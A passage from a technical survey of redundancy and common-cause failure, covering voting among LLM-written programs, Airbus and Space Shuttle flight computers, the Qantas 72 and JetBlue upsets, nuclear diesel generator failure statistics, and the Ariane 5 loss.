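A single problem may also be unusually prone to certain mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When the same model wrote all three programs, the figure fell to 27%. Asking the models for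 unconventional solutions made little difference.

The best pair of models in a voting set reached a reliability of 0.97, while the best model alone reached 0.98. A vote between strong and weak programs can be less reliable than the strong program alone, which is consistent with the formulas for voting. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed, and they did not test the largest models, so the exact percentages may not hold for other problems or models. But the result makes it less likely that the missile problem is an exception.

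All these experiments depend on a known correct answer. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures only because they had the gold program, and if it had shared a mistake with all 27 versions, they would have missed it. An operator has no such program, so if two versions outvote a third, the operator knows that they disagree but not which is right. The specification can also be wrong, in which case every version may implement the same mistake. Bishop therefore suggests applying diversity at a higher level where possible, for example with two protection systems that work in different ways.

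Random tests also leave out the system around the program. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million tests correspond to about 20 years of use, if an unusual event occurs every ten minutes. But each test was a separate calculation, and a real interceptor system would receive new radar data continuously. Bishop notes that small disagreements between versions would then delay a launch by only a few cycles, so some of the failures that Knight and Leveson counted might be harmless in service.

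Some operating conditions can make programs much less reliable. The NASA researchers simulated failures of the sensors that supplied data to their 20 programs. In the worst of the six conditions they tested, the average program failed on nearly 3% of inputs, about 760 times as often as in the best.

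## The flight computers of Airbus airliners and the Space Shuttle

Airbus and NASA both used separately written programs to control real vehicles, but they arranged them differently. In an Airbus, computers of two designs share the work on every flight and automatically take over from one another. In the Space Shuttle, four identical computers flew the vehicle, and a fifth with different software was on standby, to take over only if a pilot pressed a button. Both systems had faults that an experiment on isolated programs could not have revealed, because the faults arose from the computers' interactions with their sensors or with each other.

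### Two channels in each Airbus computer

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, is a fly-by-wire airliner. The pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which set how far hydraulic actuators move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, separates the requirements for such a system into safety and availability. Safety means that no computer sends a wrong signal, which could swing an elevator (the surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down) to its limit. Availability means that some computer can always send the right signal.

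For safety, Airbus builds each flight computer with two channels. The command channel calculates where a control surface should be and drives the actuator. The monitoring channel, which has its own processor, memory, power supply and software, checks the result. If the two channels' results differ too much, relays disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft, and another computer has to take over.

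Even two healthy channels don't agree exactly, partly because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain that engineers therefore set a threshold for the difference and a minimum time it must last before a computer disconnects itself. If these limits are too small, healthy computers will disconnect, and if they are too large, a wrong signal can reach the control surfaces. Engineers also have to check that the aircraft can withstand any error too small or too short to detect. A monitoring channel can itself fail undetected, leaving the other channel unmonitored, so each computer tests itself at least once a day, when the aircraft's power comes on.

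### Two types of computer

Airbus uses two types of computer to guard against design errors. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around one make of microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around another. Either type can move the elevators. Each type has separate software for its command and monitoring channels, so the aircraft carries four programs, although one could have been enough. The larger A330 and A340 have three primary and two secondary computers and follow the same principle.

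Airbus also gives its two types of computer different functional specifications, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from the same one. The secondary computers leave out refinements such as automatic stall protection, and Traverse and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes them more robust. On the first A340s, a software tool generated part of the primary computers' code, while programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand.

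Keeping the designs different has become harder because fewer companies now make electronic components. Two teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus responded by having its hardware teams agree to use different parts. This requires the teams to talk to each other, which the N-version experimenters had barred their programmers from doing in order to keep the programs diverse.

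To keep control available, each computer is always active for some functions and on standby for others. On the A340-600, the first primary computer normally controls pitch. If it fails, the second primary takes over, then one secondary computer, then the other. Any one of these four can control the aircraft. According to Traverse and colleagues, three would meet the safety targets, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one computer broken.

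When another computer takes over, the source of power also changes. The first primary moves the elevators with one hydraulic circuit, and the second uses the other two, one on each side. Any one of the three circuits is enough to control the aircraft, and if all the engines stop, a small turbine in the airflow can pressurize one of them. Two separate networks supply the electricity, with an emergency generator and batteries as backup. Airbus also installs the computers in three different places and runs some cables under the floor, some overhead and others through the cargo compartment, so that damage to one part of the aircraft should not disable everything.

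If every computer stops, A320 and A340 pilots can still move the rudder and horizontal stabilizer mechanically. The slides for a 2004 talk by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, also titled *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe this as a way to keep flying safely while the crew restores the computers. Airbus expects such a failure to be extremely improbable and claims no credit for the mechanical backup in certification, but the backup, like Hansson's lifeboats, is there in case the analysis is wrong.

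### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the rule the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. An Airbus has several and steps down from one to the next as sensors or computers fail.

In normal law, the position of the stick sets how hard the aircraft should pull up or push down, measured in multiples of gravity, and the computers work out the surface movements that achieve it. They also enforce limits. On the A320, for example, the pilot can't pull more than 2.5 g, bank more than 65 degrees, or stall the aircraft by pulling back too far. In alternate law, the computers respond to the stick in much the same way, but some of the protections are gone and the crew has to rely on warnings. In direct law, each surface moves in proportion to the stick, as on a conventional airplane.

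The sophisticated laws need reliable measurements of the aircraft's airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Three air data inertial reference units supply these measurements. With all three working, the computers can compare their readings and apply full protection. With only one left, they can only partly check its readings against other instruments, so they replace the protections with warnings. With none, they use direct law. Briere and colleagues report that Airbus put the normal laws in one type of computer and only direct laws in the other, so that a mistake in the complicated laws could not affect both.

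### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three reference units began to send false readings in short spikes. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply down, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the pilots recovered it.

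The other two reference units were working normally, so the primary computers had enough information to ignore the faulty one. They compared the angles of attack from all three units and, if these were consistent, used the average of the first two. If one of the first two strayed too far from the middle reading, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they stopped using it for the rest of the flight. After a shorter spike, they accepted the next reading as valid once the 1.2 seconds ended.

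This procedure could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting change or a slow drift. It failed if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. On Flight 72, the faulty unit then gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees, while the second unit gave 2.3. The computers averaged them to about 26 degrees, which would have meant the aircraft was about to stall. The middle of the three readings would have stayed close to 2.3.

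Two protections reacted. The one that lowers the nose to prevent a stall added 4 degrees of elevator movement, and the one that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks did not affect the pitch.

The monitoring channel could not protect against the false readings because it had received them too. It raised an alarm only because it had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments from the command channel, so the two calculated different elevator positions. The system treated the first primary computer as faulty and transferred control of the elevators to the second. Less than three minutes after the first upset, more spikes got through and the second primary computer pitched the aircraft down again. The system then transferred the elevators to a secondary computer and reverted to alternate law.

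This time the loss of function seems to have helped. Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded elevator movement only if the aircraft had switched to the simpler alternate law partway through the second upset. The switch removed the stall protection, which the false data had made hazardous, so the elevators moved by about 6 degrees instead of 10.

Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, formal safety assessment, simulations and tests had not revealed the flaw. The designers had considered whether two reference units could give similar wrong readings at once, and had judged this extremely improbable. They had not fully considered the effect of repeated spikes from a single unit. The ATSB found that the unit had probably labelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack, an error its self-tests were not designed to detect.

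The investigators never found what triggered the mislabeling. They considered software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to say. The fault occurred three times in that model's 128 million hours of operation. Two of the three occurrences were in the same unit, which suggests that a few units were unusually susceptible.

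The system had met its numerical safety targets. The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB classified it as "hazardous", a category one step below "catastrophic" for which the rules allow a higher probability. Other features of the design made a crash unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, which is long enough for the computers to reject a unit whose data stays wrong. Airbus nevertheless redesigned how the computers process angle of attack to prevent the same failure from recurring.

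### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the US investigators' account, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida, and 15 people went to the hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

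JetBlue traced the pitch-down to the second of the aircraft's two ELACs and replaced that computer, according to a maintenance filing cited in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The autopilot stayed on throughout. A preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and "likely" occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

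During a switchover, a standby computer is supposed to take control with little or no jerk. The early findings leave open whether ELAC 2 sent a wrong command before its monitoring channel cut it off or the handover itself went wrong. In either case, this was a failure of coverage, because spare computers were available but did not prevent several seconds of unwanted movement.

By December, engineers were discussing the incident on a system-safety mailing list under the heading *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* A recall suggests a problem that could affect other aircraft, but neither the recall nor the replacement of the unit shows what went wrong inside the computer. It is therefore too early to classify the event as either a design error common to every ELAC or the failure of a single unit.

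### Four votes on the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle had no mechanical connection between the pilots and the control surfaces, so it could not fly without its computers. NASA first wanted it to keep its full function after two computer failures and return safely after a third, which would have taken five computers. To save money and time, NASA settled for full function after one failure and a safe return after a second, a standard called fail-operational, fail-safe. Garman (1981), deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that this took four computers because a vote needs three, and three had to remain after the first failure.

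During ascent and descent, all four ran the same program on the same data. Their clocks drifted apart, so comparing their answers now and then was not enough. Whenever a computer read an input, delivered an output or moved to a new task, it sent the others a short code and waited up to four thousandths of a second for theirs. If one computer sent the wrong code or was late, the others ignored it from then on. They also compared a summary of their latest commands about six times a second, and declared a computer failed after three mismatches in a row.

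The final vote took place at the actuators. Each had four channels, so if one computer sent a wrong command, the other three overpowered it. The faulty computer kept sending commands until the crew switched it off. NASA did not allow automatic shutdown because, according to Tomayko (1988) in *Computers in Spaceflight*, a shared software error could then have turned off all the computers. The arrangement handled a hardware failure on the first free flight of the test vehicle *Enterprise*, when one computer failed just as the vehicle separated from its carrier aircraft and the crew still landed safely.

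Tomayko reports the reliability projections behind the choice of four computers. Engineers expected failures of a three-computer system to cause three losses of a fly-by-wire aircraft in a million flights, and failures of a four-computer system to cause four in a billion. The voting formulas, 3 × 0.001² and 4 × 0.001³, give these figures if each computer fails on one flight in 1,000 and all fail independently. If 1% of each computer's failures had a cause that disabled all the computers, the figures would be about 13 and 10 in a million. The fourth computer would then reduce the risk by about a quarter instead of by a factor of 750.

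### A fifth computer with different software

In 1976, NASA decided to load a fifth computer with a separately written program in case a programming error stopped the other four at once. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* also cites concern about the complexity of keeping four computers so closely synchronized. NASA required that the backup not reduce the reliability or performance of the primary system, which turned out to be hard to achieve.

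IBM wrote the primary software in Houston. Rockwell International wrote the backup in California, with a different operating system, and a different part of NASA managed the contract. The backup could do little more than take the Shuttle to orbit, handle some emergencies on the way up, and bring it home. A pilot engaged it by pressing a button on the hand controller and could not switch back afterward.

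The two programs still had a lot in common. Rockwell and IBM worked from the same requirements, wrote in the same programming language, HAL/S, and used the same compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Both programs ran on the same model of computer. A mistake in the requirements or the compiler, or a design flaw in the hardware, could therefore have affected all five computers.

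The compiler was a source of risk. In June 1983, days before the Shuttle's seventh flight, an IBM employee found a bug in the compiler's latest release. Programmers had already used that release on more than 200 modules of flight software, and all of them had to be checked before the launch. Tomayko doesn't report any effect on the backup software, so the case shows only that a compiler error could spread widely through one program.

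While on standby, the backup also relied on the primary computers for its information, reading the sensor data as they fetched it. If the primaries failed and the data stopped, the backup could estimate the Shuttle's position and speed for only a short time, so astronauts trained to decide quickly. To protect the backup from a malfunctioning primary, its programmers made it stop reading any data line that carried something unexpected.

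This was awkward because the two operating systems kept time differently. The backup gave each task a fixed slot in every cycle. The primary system always ran the most important task first and delayed the others when it was busy, which helped it survive overloads but made its timing less regular. Rockwell had argued for two years that the primary system should use fixed slots, and after losing that argument it used them in the backup. IBM then had to make the primary system's timing more regular so that the backup could follow it, and changed all but a few of the repeating tasks.

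### The launch delay of April 1981

NASA planned to launch the first Shuttle on Friday, April 10, 1981. About 20 minutes before liftoff, the crew tried to start the backup, but it could not synchronize with the primary computers. Because the primaries had been running without trouble for almost 30 hours, everyone at first suspected the backup. Garman describes how the engineers traced the fault to the primaries instead.

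The computers needed to agree on the time. If each had read its own clock, the readings would have differed slightly, and some computers might have acted one cycle before others. So they used the time of the next task on their list of upcoming tasks as the current time. It was the same in every computer and always just ahead of the true time, which was close enough. Only the first computer to start could read its own clock, because its list was supposed to be empty.

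About two years before the launch, a programmer had changed how the first computer prepared its data lines at startup. The new routine contained a short delay, which put an entry on the list. Because the list was no longer empty, the computer used that entry's time, which was slightly in the future, as the current time. At first the difference was too small to matter.

A year later, engineers increased the delay slightly because the same routine also ran at other times, when it could briefly overload a computer during flight control. The longer delay fixed that problem but created a 1-in-67 chance of an error when the first computer started up. The computer would calculate when its repeating tasks should begin and compare that with an incorrect value for the current time, which would make the starting time appear to have already passed. The operating system would then begin the tasks one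 cycle later.

When technicians switched on the first computer about 30 hours before the planned launch, almost every task in the primary system began running one cycle late. The tasks that IBM had left unchanged, including the one that collected commands from mission control, ran on time and so appeared one cycle early relative to the others. The primary computers could run this way indefinitely. But the backup detected data requests when none were due, treated them as interference, and stopped reading data from two of the four groups of data lines.

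By the afternoon, engineers understood most of this, but not how the starting time could have ended up in the past. They restarted the computers on Friday night, the timing was correct, and NASA launched the Shuttle on Sunday. About eight hours after liftoff, an IBM analyst's suggestion led them to the delay.

Testing was unlikely to find the problem. With a 1-in-67 risk at each startup, engineers would need about 200 complete startups for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Most simulations skipped the startup to save time, and many laboratories lacked an accurate enough model of the telemetry. The fault apparently appeared in one laboratory four months before the launch, but Garman explains that testers could easily mistake such an event for a quirk of the equipment, since a second attempt would usually work. Nobody checking a delay in the data-line routine had reason to look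 at how the first computer set its clock.

### Whether the backup made the Shuttle safer

Garman reports that people within the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. It protected against a software error that stopped all four primary computers, but it also complicated the system and may have become what he calls a "crutch". Tomayko quotes a harsher judgment from him, that "we probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding it. He thought IBM's programmers were under less pressure once the crew's survival no longer depended on their work alone, and that they had compromised the primary system to suit the backup.

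The launch delay supports part of this case. The timing error was harmless to the primary system, and without the backup the launch could have gone ahead. But the two-day delay happened on the ground and put nobody in danger, so it is better evidence that the backup added complexity than that it made flights riskier. Garman says that the first effect of adapting the primary system was to make it more efficient, and that almost everyone who worked on it felt more comfortable with a backup.

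If the backup would have saved the Shuttle in four out of five cases in which the primary software failed, it was worth having unless its presence made such failures more than five times as likely, leaving aside any harm it caused directly. If it would have saved the Shuttle in only one case in five, a 25% increase in failures would have canceled the benefit. Nobody could measure how often the backup would have worked or how much it increased failures. The shared requirements, the crew's short time to react and the backup's reliance on the primaries for data are reasons to doubt the four-in-five figure.

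### Airbus and Shuttle compared

| | Airbus A320 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-control computers | Two ELACs and three SECs, each with two channels | Four primaries and one backup |
| What differs | Manufacturer, processor, functional specification, software | Software developer, operating system |
| What is shared | Sensor data, specification language | Requirements, programming language, compiler, computer model, sensor data |
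| Who switches | The computers, almost instantly | The crew, by pressing a button |
| What the last computers can do | Fly in direct law, without protections | Ascend and return, with no way back to the primaries |

Airbus's computers differ in more ways than the Shuttle's did, so its design protects against a wider range of shared faults. A chip model that overheats, for example, might disable every Airbus computer of one type but not the other. The Shuttle's five computers all contained the same chips, and only their software differed.

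The A320 also uses its backup computers more than the Shuttle did. The SECs move some control surfaces on every flight, so many of their faults show up while the ELACs are still working. The Shuttle's backup computer processed data on every flight but controlled nothing unless the crew engaged it.

Automatic and manual switching both have weaknesses. Airbus's computers can hand over control faster than a pilot could react, but on Flight 72 they passed it from one healthy computer to another while the false data remained. The Shuttle's designers considered automatic switching early on but rejected it because a software fault could have triggered the switch when nothing was wrong. Astronauts would instead have had to recognize that all four primary computers had failed and make the switch themselves quickly, possibly during ascent.

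### What the service records show

By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues concluded that the system was safe, "with margins". Even if there had been no catastrophic failure in that time, the flight record alone would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 75 per billion flight hours, whereas the regulators' limit is about one per billion. Likewise, 100 Shuttle flights without a primary software failure would establish only that the software fails on fewer than about 3% of flights.

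A clean record also can't show what design diversity contributed. Airbus developed its software to the strictest aviation standard and also used dissimilar computers. If nothing goes wrong, the second design may have caught the first one's errors, or there may have been few errors to catch. Telling these apart would require a fleet built with the same care but with only one design. Briere and colleagues write that Airbus used dissimilarity as an extra precaution and did not relax its software standards because of it. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the two effects impossible to separate. Similarly, if no crew ever needs a backup like the Shuttle's, its record can't show whether it would have worked.

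Cases in which one type of computer failed and the other kept working are more informative, and Traverse and colleagues report two. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature shut down both ELACs. Airbus had required the computers to work without ventilation, but a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers until the crew reset them. In both cases, the secondary computers remained available.

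These two flights are good evidence that different hardware can protect an aircraft from a fault shared by every computer of one type. They are weaker evidence for the value of separately written software, because both failures began with a physical component, not a programming error found in only one type of computer. However, the A340's secondary computers may also have escaped because their logic was different.

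## How often redundant components fail together in service

Airbus's engineers could cite only two flights on which a single cause disabled every flight computer of one type. The US nuclear industry has a much longer record because its plants regularly test their standby equipment and report failures. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with 405 events from 1997 to 2020. Some involve emergency diesel generators, which must start and power a plant's safety equipment if the grid supply fails.

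### From event reports to alpha factors

Analysts find common-cause failures by searching the reports that plants file with the NRC and the industry's own failure records, as Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists the criteria. At least two components in the same system must fail or deteriorate close enough together to put the system's task in doubt. They must share a single cause, which can't be the failure of other equipment. If a broken cooling pump stops two generators, for example, risk analysts model that dependence separately.

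The analysts then judge how badly each component was affected. In a 2008 event, poor maintenance stopped one of five diesel generators. The analysts gave each of the other four a value of 0.1, as if it had a one-in-ten chance of failing when needed. The chance that all four would have worked is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so they counted the event as 0.66 of a single failure, 0.29 of a double failure and 0.0001 of a loss of all five. If they had chosen 0.3 instead of 0.1, the event would have counted as 0.0081 of a loss of all five, 81 times as much.

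From these counts they calculate alpha factors, the shares of failure events that involve one, two, three or more components. If nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k of m components failed,

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

For a pair of generators, α₂ is the share of failure events that disable both, and it works much like the common-cause fraction b in the earlier formulas. Because shared failures are so few, Ma and Kvarfordt combine the counts for each component type with a prior, a starting estimate based on 1997–2015 data from many component types.

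### Losing two or four diesel generators

Between 2006 and 2020, the database recorded six common-cause failures of diesel generators and about 500 independent failures. The table gives Ma and Kvarfordt's alpha factors for three kinds of failure. The single-generator probabilities are representative values from Degonish's *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (2026). Degonish doesn't specify the length of run that the last of these covers. The other probabilities follow from these figures.

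| | Fails to start | Fails to take load and run | Fails later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause events, 2006–2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| α₂ in a group of two | 0.0083 | 0.0056 | 0.0138 |
| α₄ in a group of four | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |
| One generator fails | 0.0022 | 0.0033 | 0.0012 |
| Both of two fail, per million | 23 | 29 | 18 |
| Same, if independent | 4.9 | 11 | 1.4 |
| All four fail, per million | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
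| Same, if independent | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

The probability that two generators both fail to start from a shared cause is 0.0083 × 0.0022, or about 18 in a million. Coinciding separate failures add about 5 in a million, so the pair fails about five times as often as it would if the generators were independent. The probability that four generators all fail to start is 2.7 in a million, nearly all of it from α₄ × 0.0022, which is about 110,000 times the figure under independence. Going from two generators to four makes a complete failure to start about nine times less likely, compared with 200,000 times if the generators were independent.

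The estimates for four generators are much less certain than those for two. The only common-cause failure to start occurred at a plant with two generators, where an inadequate procedure disabled both. To apply this event to a group of four, the analysts assumed that each additional generator would have failed with a probability of 0.5, so they counted it as a quarter of a four-generator loss. Before 2003 the recommended probability was 0.85, which would have raised the count to almost three-quarters.

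That quarter of an event supplies about half of the evidence behind α₄ for failures to start, and the prior supplies the rest. For failures to take load and run, all of the evidence comes from the prior. The 90% range of α₄ for failures to start is 0.000004 to 0.0047, a factor of more than 1,000. Even at the bottom of that range, all four generators would fail to start more than 300 times as often as independence predicts. The data therefore give much stronger evidence against independence than for any particular rate.

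*System Study* (Ma, 2022) modeled the emergency power systems of 104 American reactors, taking into account generators out of service for maintenance and faults in cooling and electrical equipment. The average probability that the system fails to start is 931 in a million at plants that need one generator out of two, 345 in a million at plants that need one out of three, and 44 in a million at plants with four or more. The first figure is far above the 23 in a million for two generators that both fail to start, partly because a pair has no redundancy while one generator is under repair. These results come from a model based on older data, and the plants differ in more than their number of generators, but the gain from extra generators is again modest.

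Shared causes matter more when each unit rarely fails on its own. For failures to take load, the most common kind in the table, the pair's failure probability is about three times what it would be if the units failed independently. For later failures, the rarest kind, the ratio is 13. A twin-engine airliner is a more extreme case. Suppose an engine shuts down once in 100,000 hours, the flight lasts eight hours, and after a shutdown the crew needs three hours to reach an airport. If the engines failed independently, both would stop on about one flight in 200 million (2 × 8 × 0.00001 × 3 × 0.00001). If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, both would stop on about one flight in 6 million. These rates are invented, but the example shows that a long record of single shutdowns isn't enough to establish the risk of a double one.

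### Causes and couplings

The database distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling, which is the reason the cause affected several components. If a faulty procedure disables two generators, the procedure is the cause, and the coupling is that mechanics used it on both. Ma and Kvarfordt found that design was the most common cause among all events from 2006 to 2020, followed by human error and the environment. Design was also the most common coupling, ahead of maintenance and the environment.

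The order changes for complete events, in which every component in the group failed fully at about the same time. The environment, human error and design cause similar numbers of these events, and the environment is the most common coupling factor. The six diesel generator events, only two of which were complete, don't follow this pattern. Human error caused two of the six, design or manufacturing caused two, faults in a part of the generator caused two, and the environment caused none.

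How often a failure is shared also depends on the equipment. Traveling screens keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. For clogging under extreme conditions, their α₂ is 0.15, about 18 times the value for diesel generators that fail to start. Screens that draw on the same water can all receive the same debris, so a second screen gives poor protection against a surge of debris. An engineer who used the diesel figure for screens would greatly overestimate the benefit of having two.

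The analysts also recorded what might have prevented each event. They named changes to maintenance most often, while greater diversity ranked fourth for all events and third for complete ones. They made these judgments after the events, without testing the remedies. Still, a second make of generator gives little protection if the same mechanics make the same mistake on both.

### Estimates for each cause

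An average alpha factor may mislead an inspector who already knows why one component failed. For example, corrosion in one pump and a flood in the pump room imply different risks for a neighbouring pump. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives separate alpha factors for five groups of causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the overall α₂ is 0.011, but it is 0.035 for environmental causes, 0.019 for human error and 0.015 for design. The overall figure is low because most single failures come from causes that seldom affect more than one pump.

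Dividing a small number of events among five causes leaves very few for each. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, objects that many of the resulting estimates depend mainly on the prior and have wide uncertainty ranges. It also criticizes the rule that analysts assign each event only one cause. If a badly designed seal fails because mechanics fitted it wrongly, the analyst has to choose between design and human error.

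Ma and colleagues prefer to separate the data by type of component. With a prior based only on generators, the alpha factors for generators would typically fall by 10% to 70%. They planned to use such priors in the next update, which would cover data from 2011 to 2025. With a 70% reduction, the chance that two generators both fail to start would be about twice what it would be if they failed independently. The chance that four generators all fail to start would still be about 33,000 times what it would be under independence.

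### How testing affects the numbers

Plants usually test diesel generators one at a time so that backup power stays available. If one fails, the operators have to check the other within 24 hours. Staggering the tests can reveal a shared fault sooner than testing both generators on the same day once a month, because either generator's test can expose it.

It also changes what the event counts mean. In each round of tests on a pair, a shared fault has two chances to appear, while a fault in one generator has only one. Shared failures therefore make up about twice as large a share of the recorded events as they would if plants tested both generators together. The calculations for the table allow for this. An analyst who used the formula for simultaneous tests with the same alpha factors would get a probability of shared failure about twice as high for two generators and four times as high for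 four. (Degonish's own table of examples doesn't show the doubling, apparently because it omits a factor of 2 from the formula.)

Degonish could assume staggered tests for diesel generators because plant rules require the follow-up check. The database doesn't record test schedules, and they may be hard to determine for other equipment. Degonish's α₂ for failures to start ranges from 0.0057 to 0.0145, depending on the assumptions about testing. This difference is larger than most improvements an engineer could hope to detect in so small a record.

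### The Nordic data book

Nuclear analysts in Sweden and Finland use a separate data book. For diesel generators, it combines the two countries' records with Germany's. In *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book*, Håkansson and Johanson (2022) estimate the rate of shared failures directly instead of as a fraction of all failures. Their rates for failure to start are 13 per million hours for a single generator, 1.3 for both generators in a pair and 0.13 for all four in a group of four.

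If operators test all the generators together every four weeks, a hidden failure lasts two weeks on average, or 336 hours. The probability that a single generator fails to start is 4,400 in a million. Shared causes disable a pair with a probability of about 440 in a million and a group of four with a probability of 45 in a million. These shared-cause probabilities are roughly 20 times the American ones. The higher failure rate of single generators explains a factor of two. The rest arises because shared failures of a pair are about a tenth as frequent as single failures in the Nordic data, but less than a hundredth as frequent in the American data.

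Some of the gap may come from the methods. The Nordic analysts coded partial failures in a way they describe as conservative on average, and the calculation assumes simultaneous tests. When Håkansson and Johanson compared their figures for groups of four with a German handbook and the NRC's 2015 estimates, using the same single-failure rate for the Nordic and American figures, the results agreed within a factor of ten. That is a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, because the risk is calculated from so few events. The American estimates have since fallen, partly because the new prior for a pair is half the old one.

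Håkansson and Johanson also warn against multiplying a general alpha factor by one plant's own failure rate. The factor, like the common-cause fraction that Littlewood discussed, may change when a plant prevents more of its single failures. In the Nordic records, the number of shared failures due to design has fallen considerably since 1990, while the number due to human error before an emergency has stayed about the same.

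### Fewer events and missing ones

American plants recorded about 33 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures fell from five a year to one every two years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* found that individual diesel generators also became more likely to start and take load in the ten years to 2020. At least part of the decline therefore probably reflects better equipment and maintenance. But fewer failures also mean less evidence about the remaining risk, and Ma and colleagues think analysts may need a new method to get meaningful estimates from so few events.

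The analysts also count failures separately for each reactor, so the data provide little evidence about how often generators at neighboring reactors on the same site fail together. Engineers generally expect this to happen less often than at a single reactor, because the generators share less equipment and fewer procedures. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns that current models may sometimes overstate the risk of shared failures, and Idaho National Laboratory is studying the question for diesel generators. The concern seems justified for ordinary maintenance errors. But a flood can reach several reactors at once, as at Fukushima, and none of the six diesel events used in the American estimates had an environmental cause.

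## Accidents in which one cause defeated every backup

Failure databases reduce each event to a few codes, whereas accident reports describe how the failure spread. Five well-documented accidents differ in what the duplicates had in common.

| Accident | Duplicates | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996 | Two inertial reference units | Design: identical software |
| United Airlines Flight 232, 1989 | Three hydraulic systems | Location: pipes close together in the tail |
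| Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, 1983 | Three engines | Maintenance: the same missing seals |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Thirteen diesel generators | Environment: one flood |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Hundreds of power plants | Control: the same response to changes in voltage |

### Shared design: Ariane 5 flight 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, just over 30 seconds after liftoff. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran on standby in case the other failed. Both shut themselves down within about a twentieth of a second of each other, according to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

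The error arose in a routine that aligns the units before launch and has no use afterward. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the project kept the routine because it had worked well. In each unit, the routine converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The processor then stopped, as the specification required after any such error.

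The standby unit failed first, so the main computer had no backup when the active unit also failed. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

Stopping the processor makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably still working. Lions attributes the rule to a culture in the Ariane program "of only addressing random hardware failures". Here the fault was in the design, so the same rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working. A unit that had ignored the error and kept sending its best estimate might have saved the rocket.

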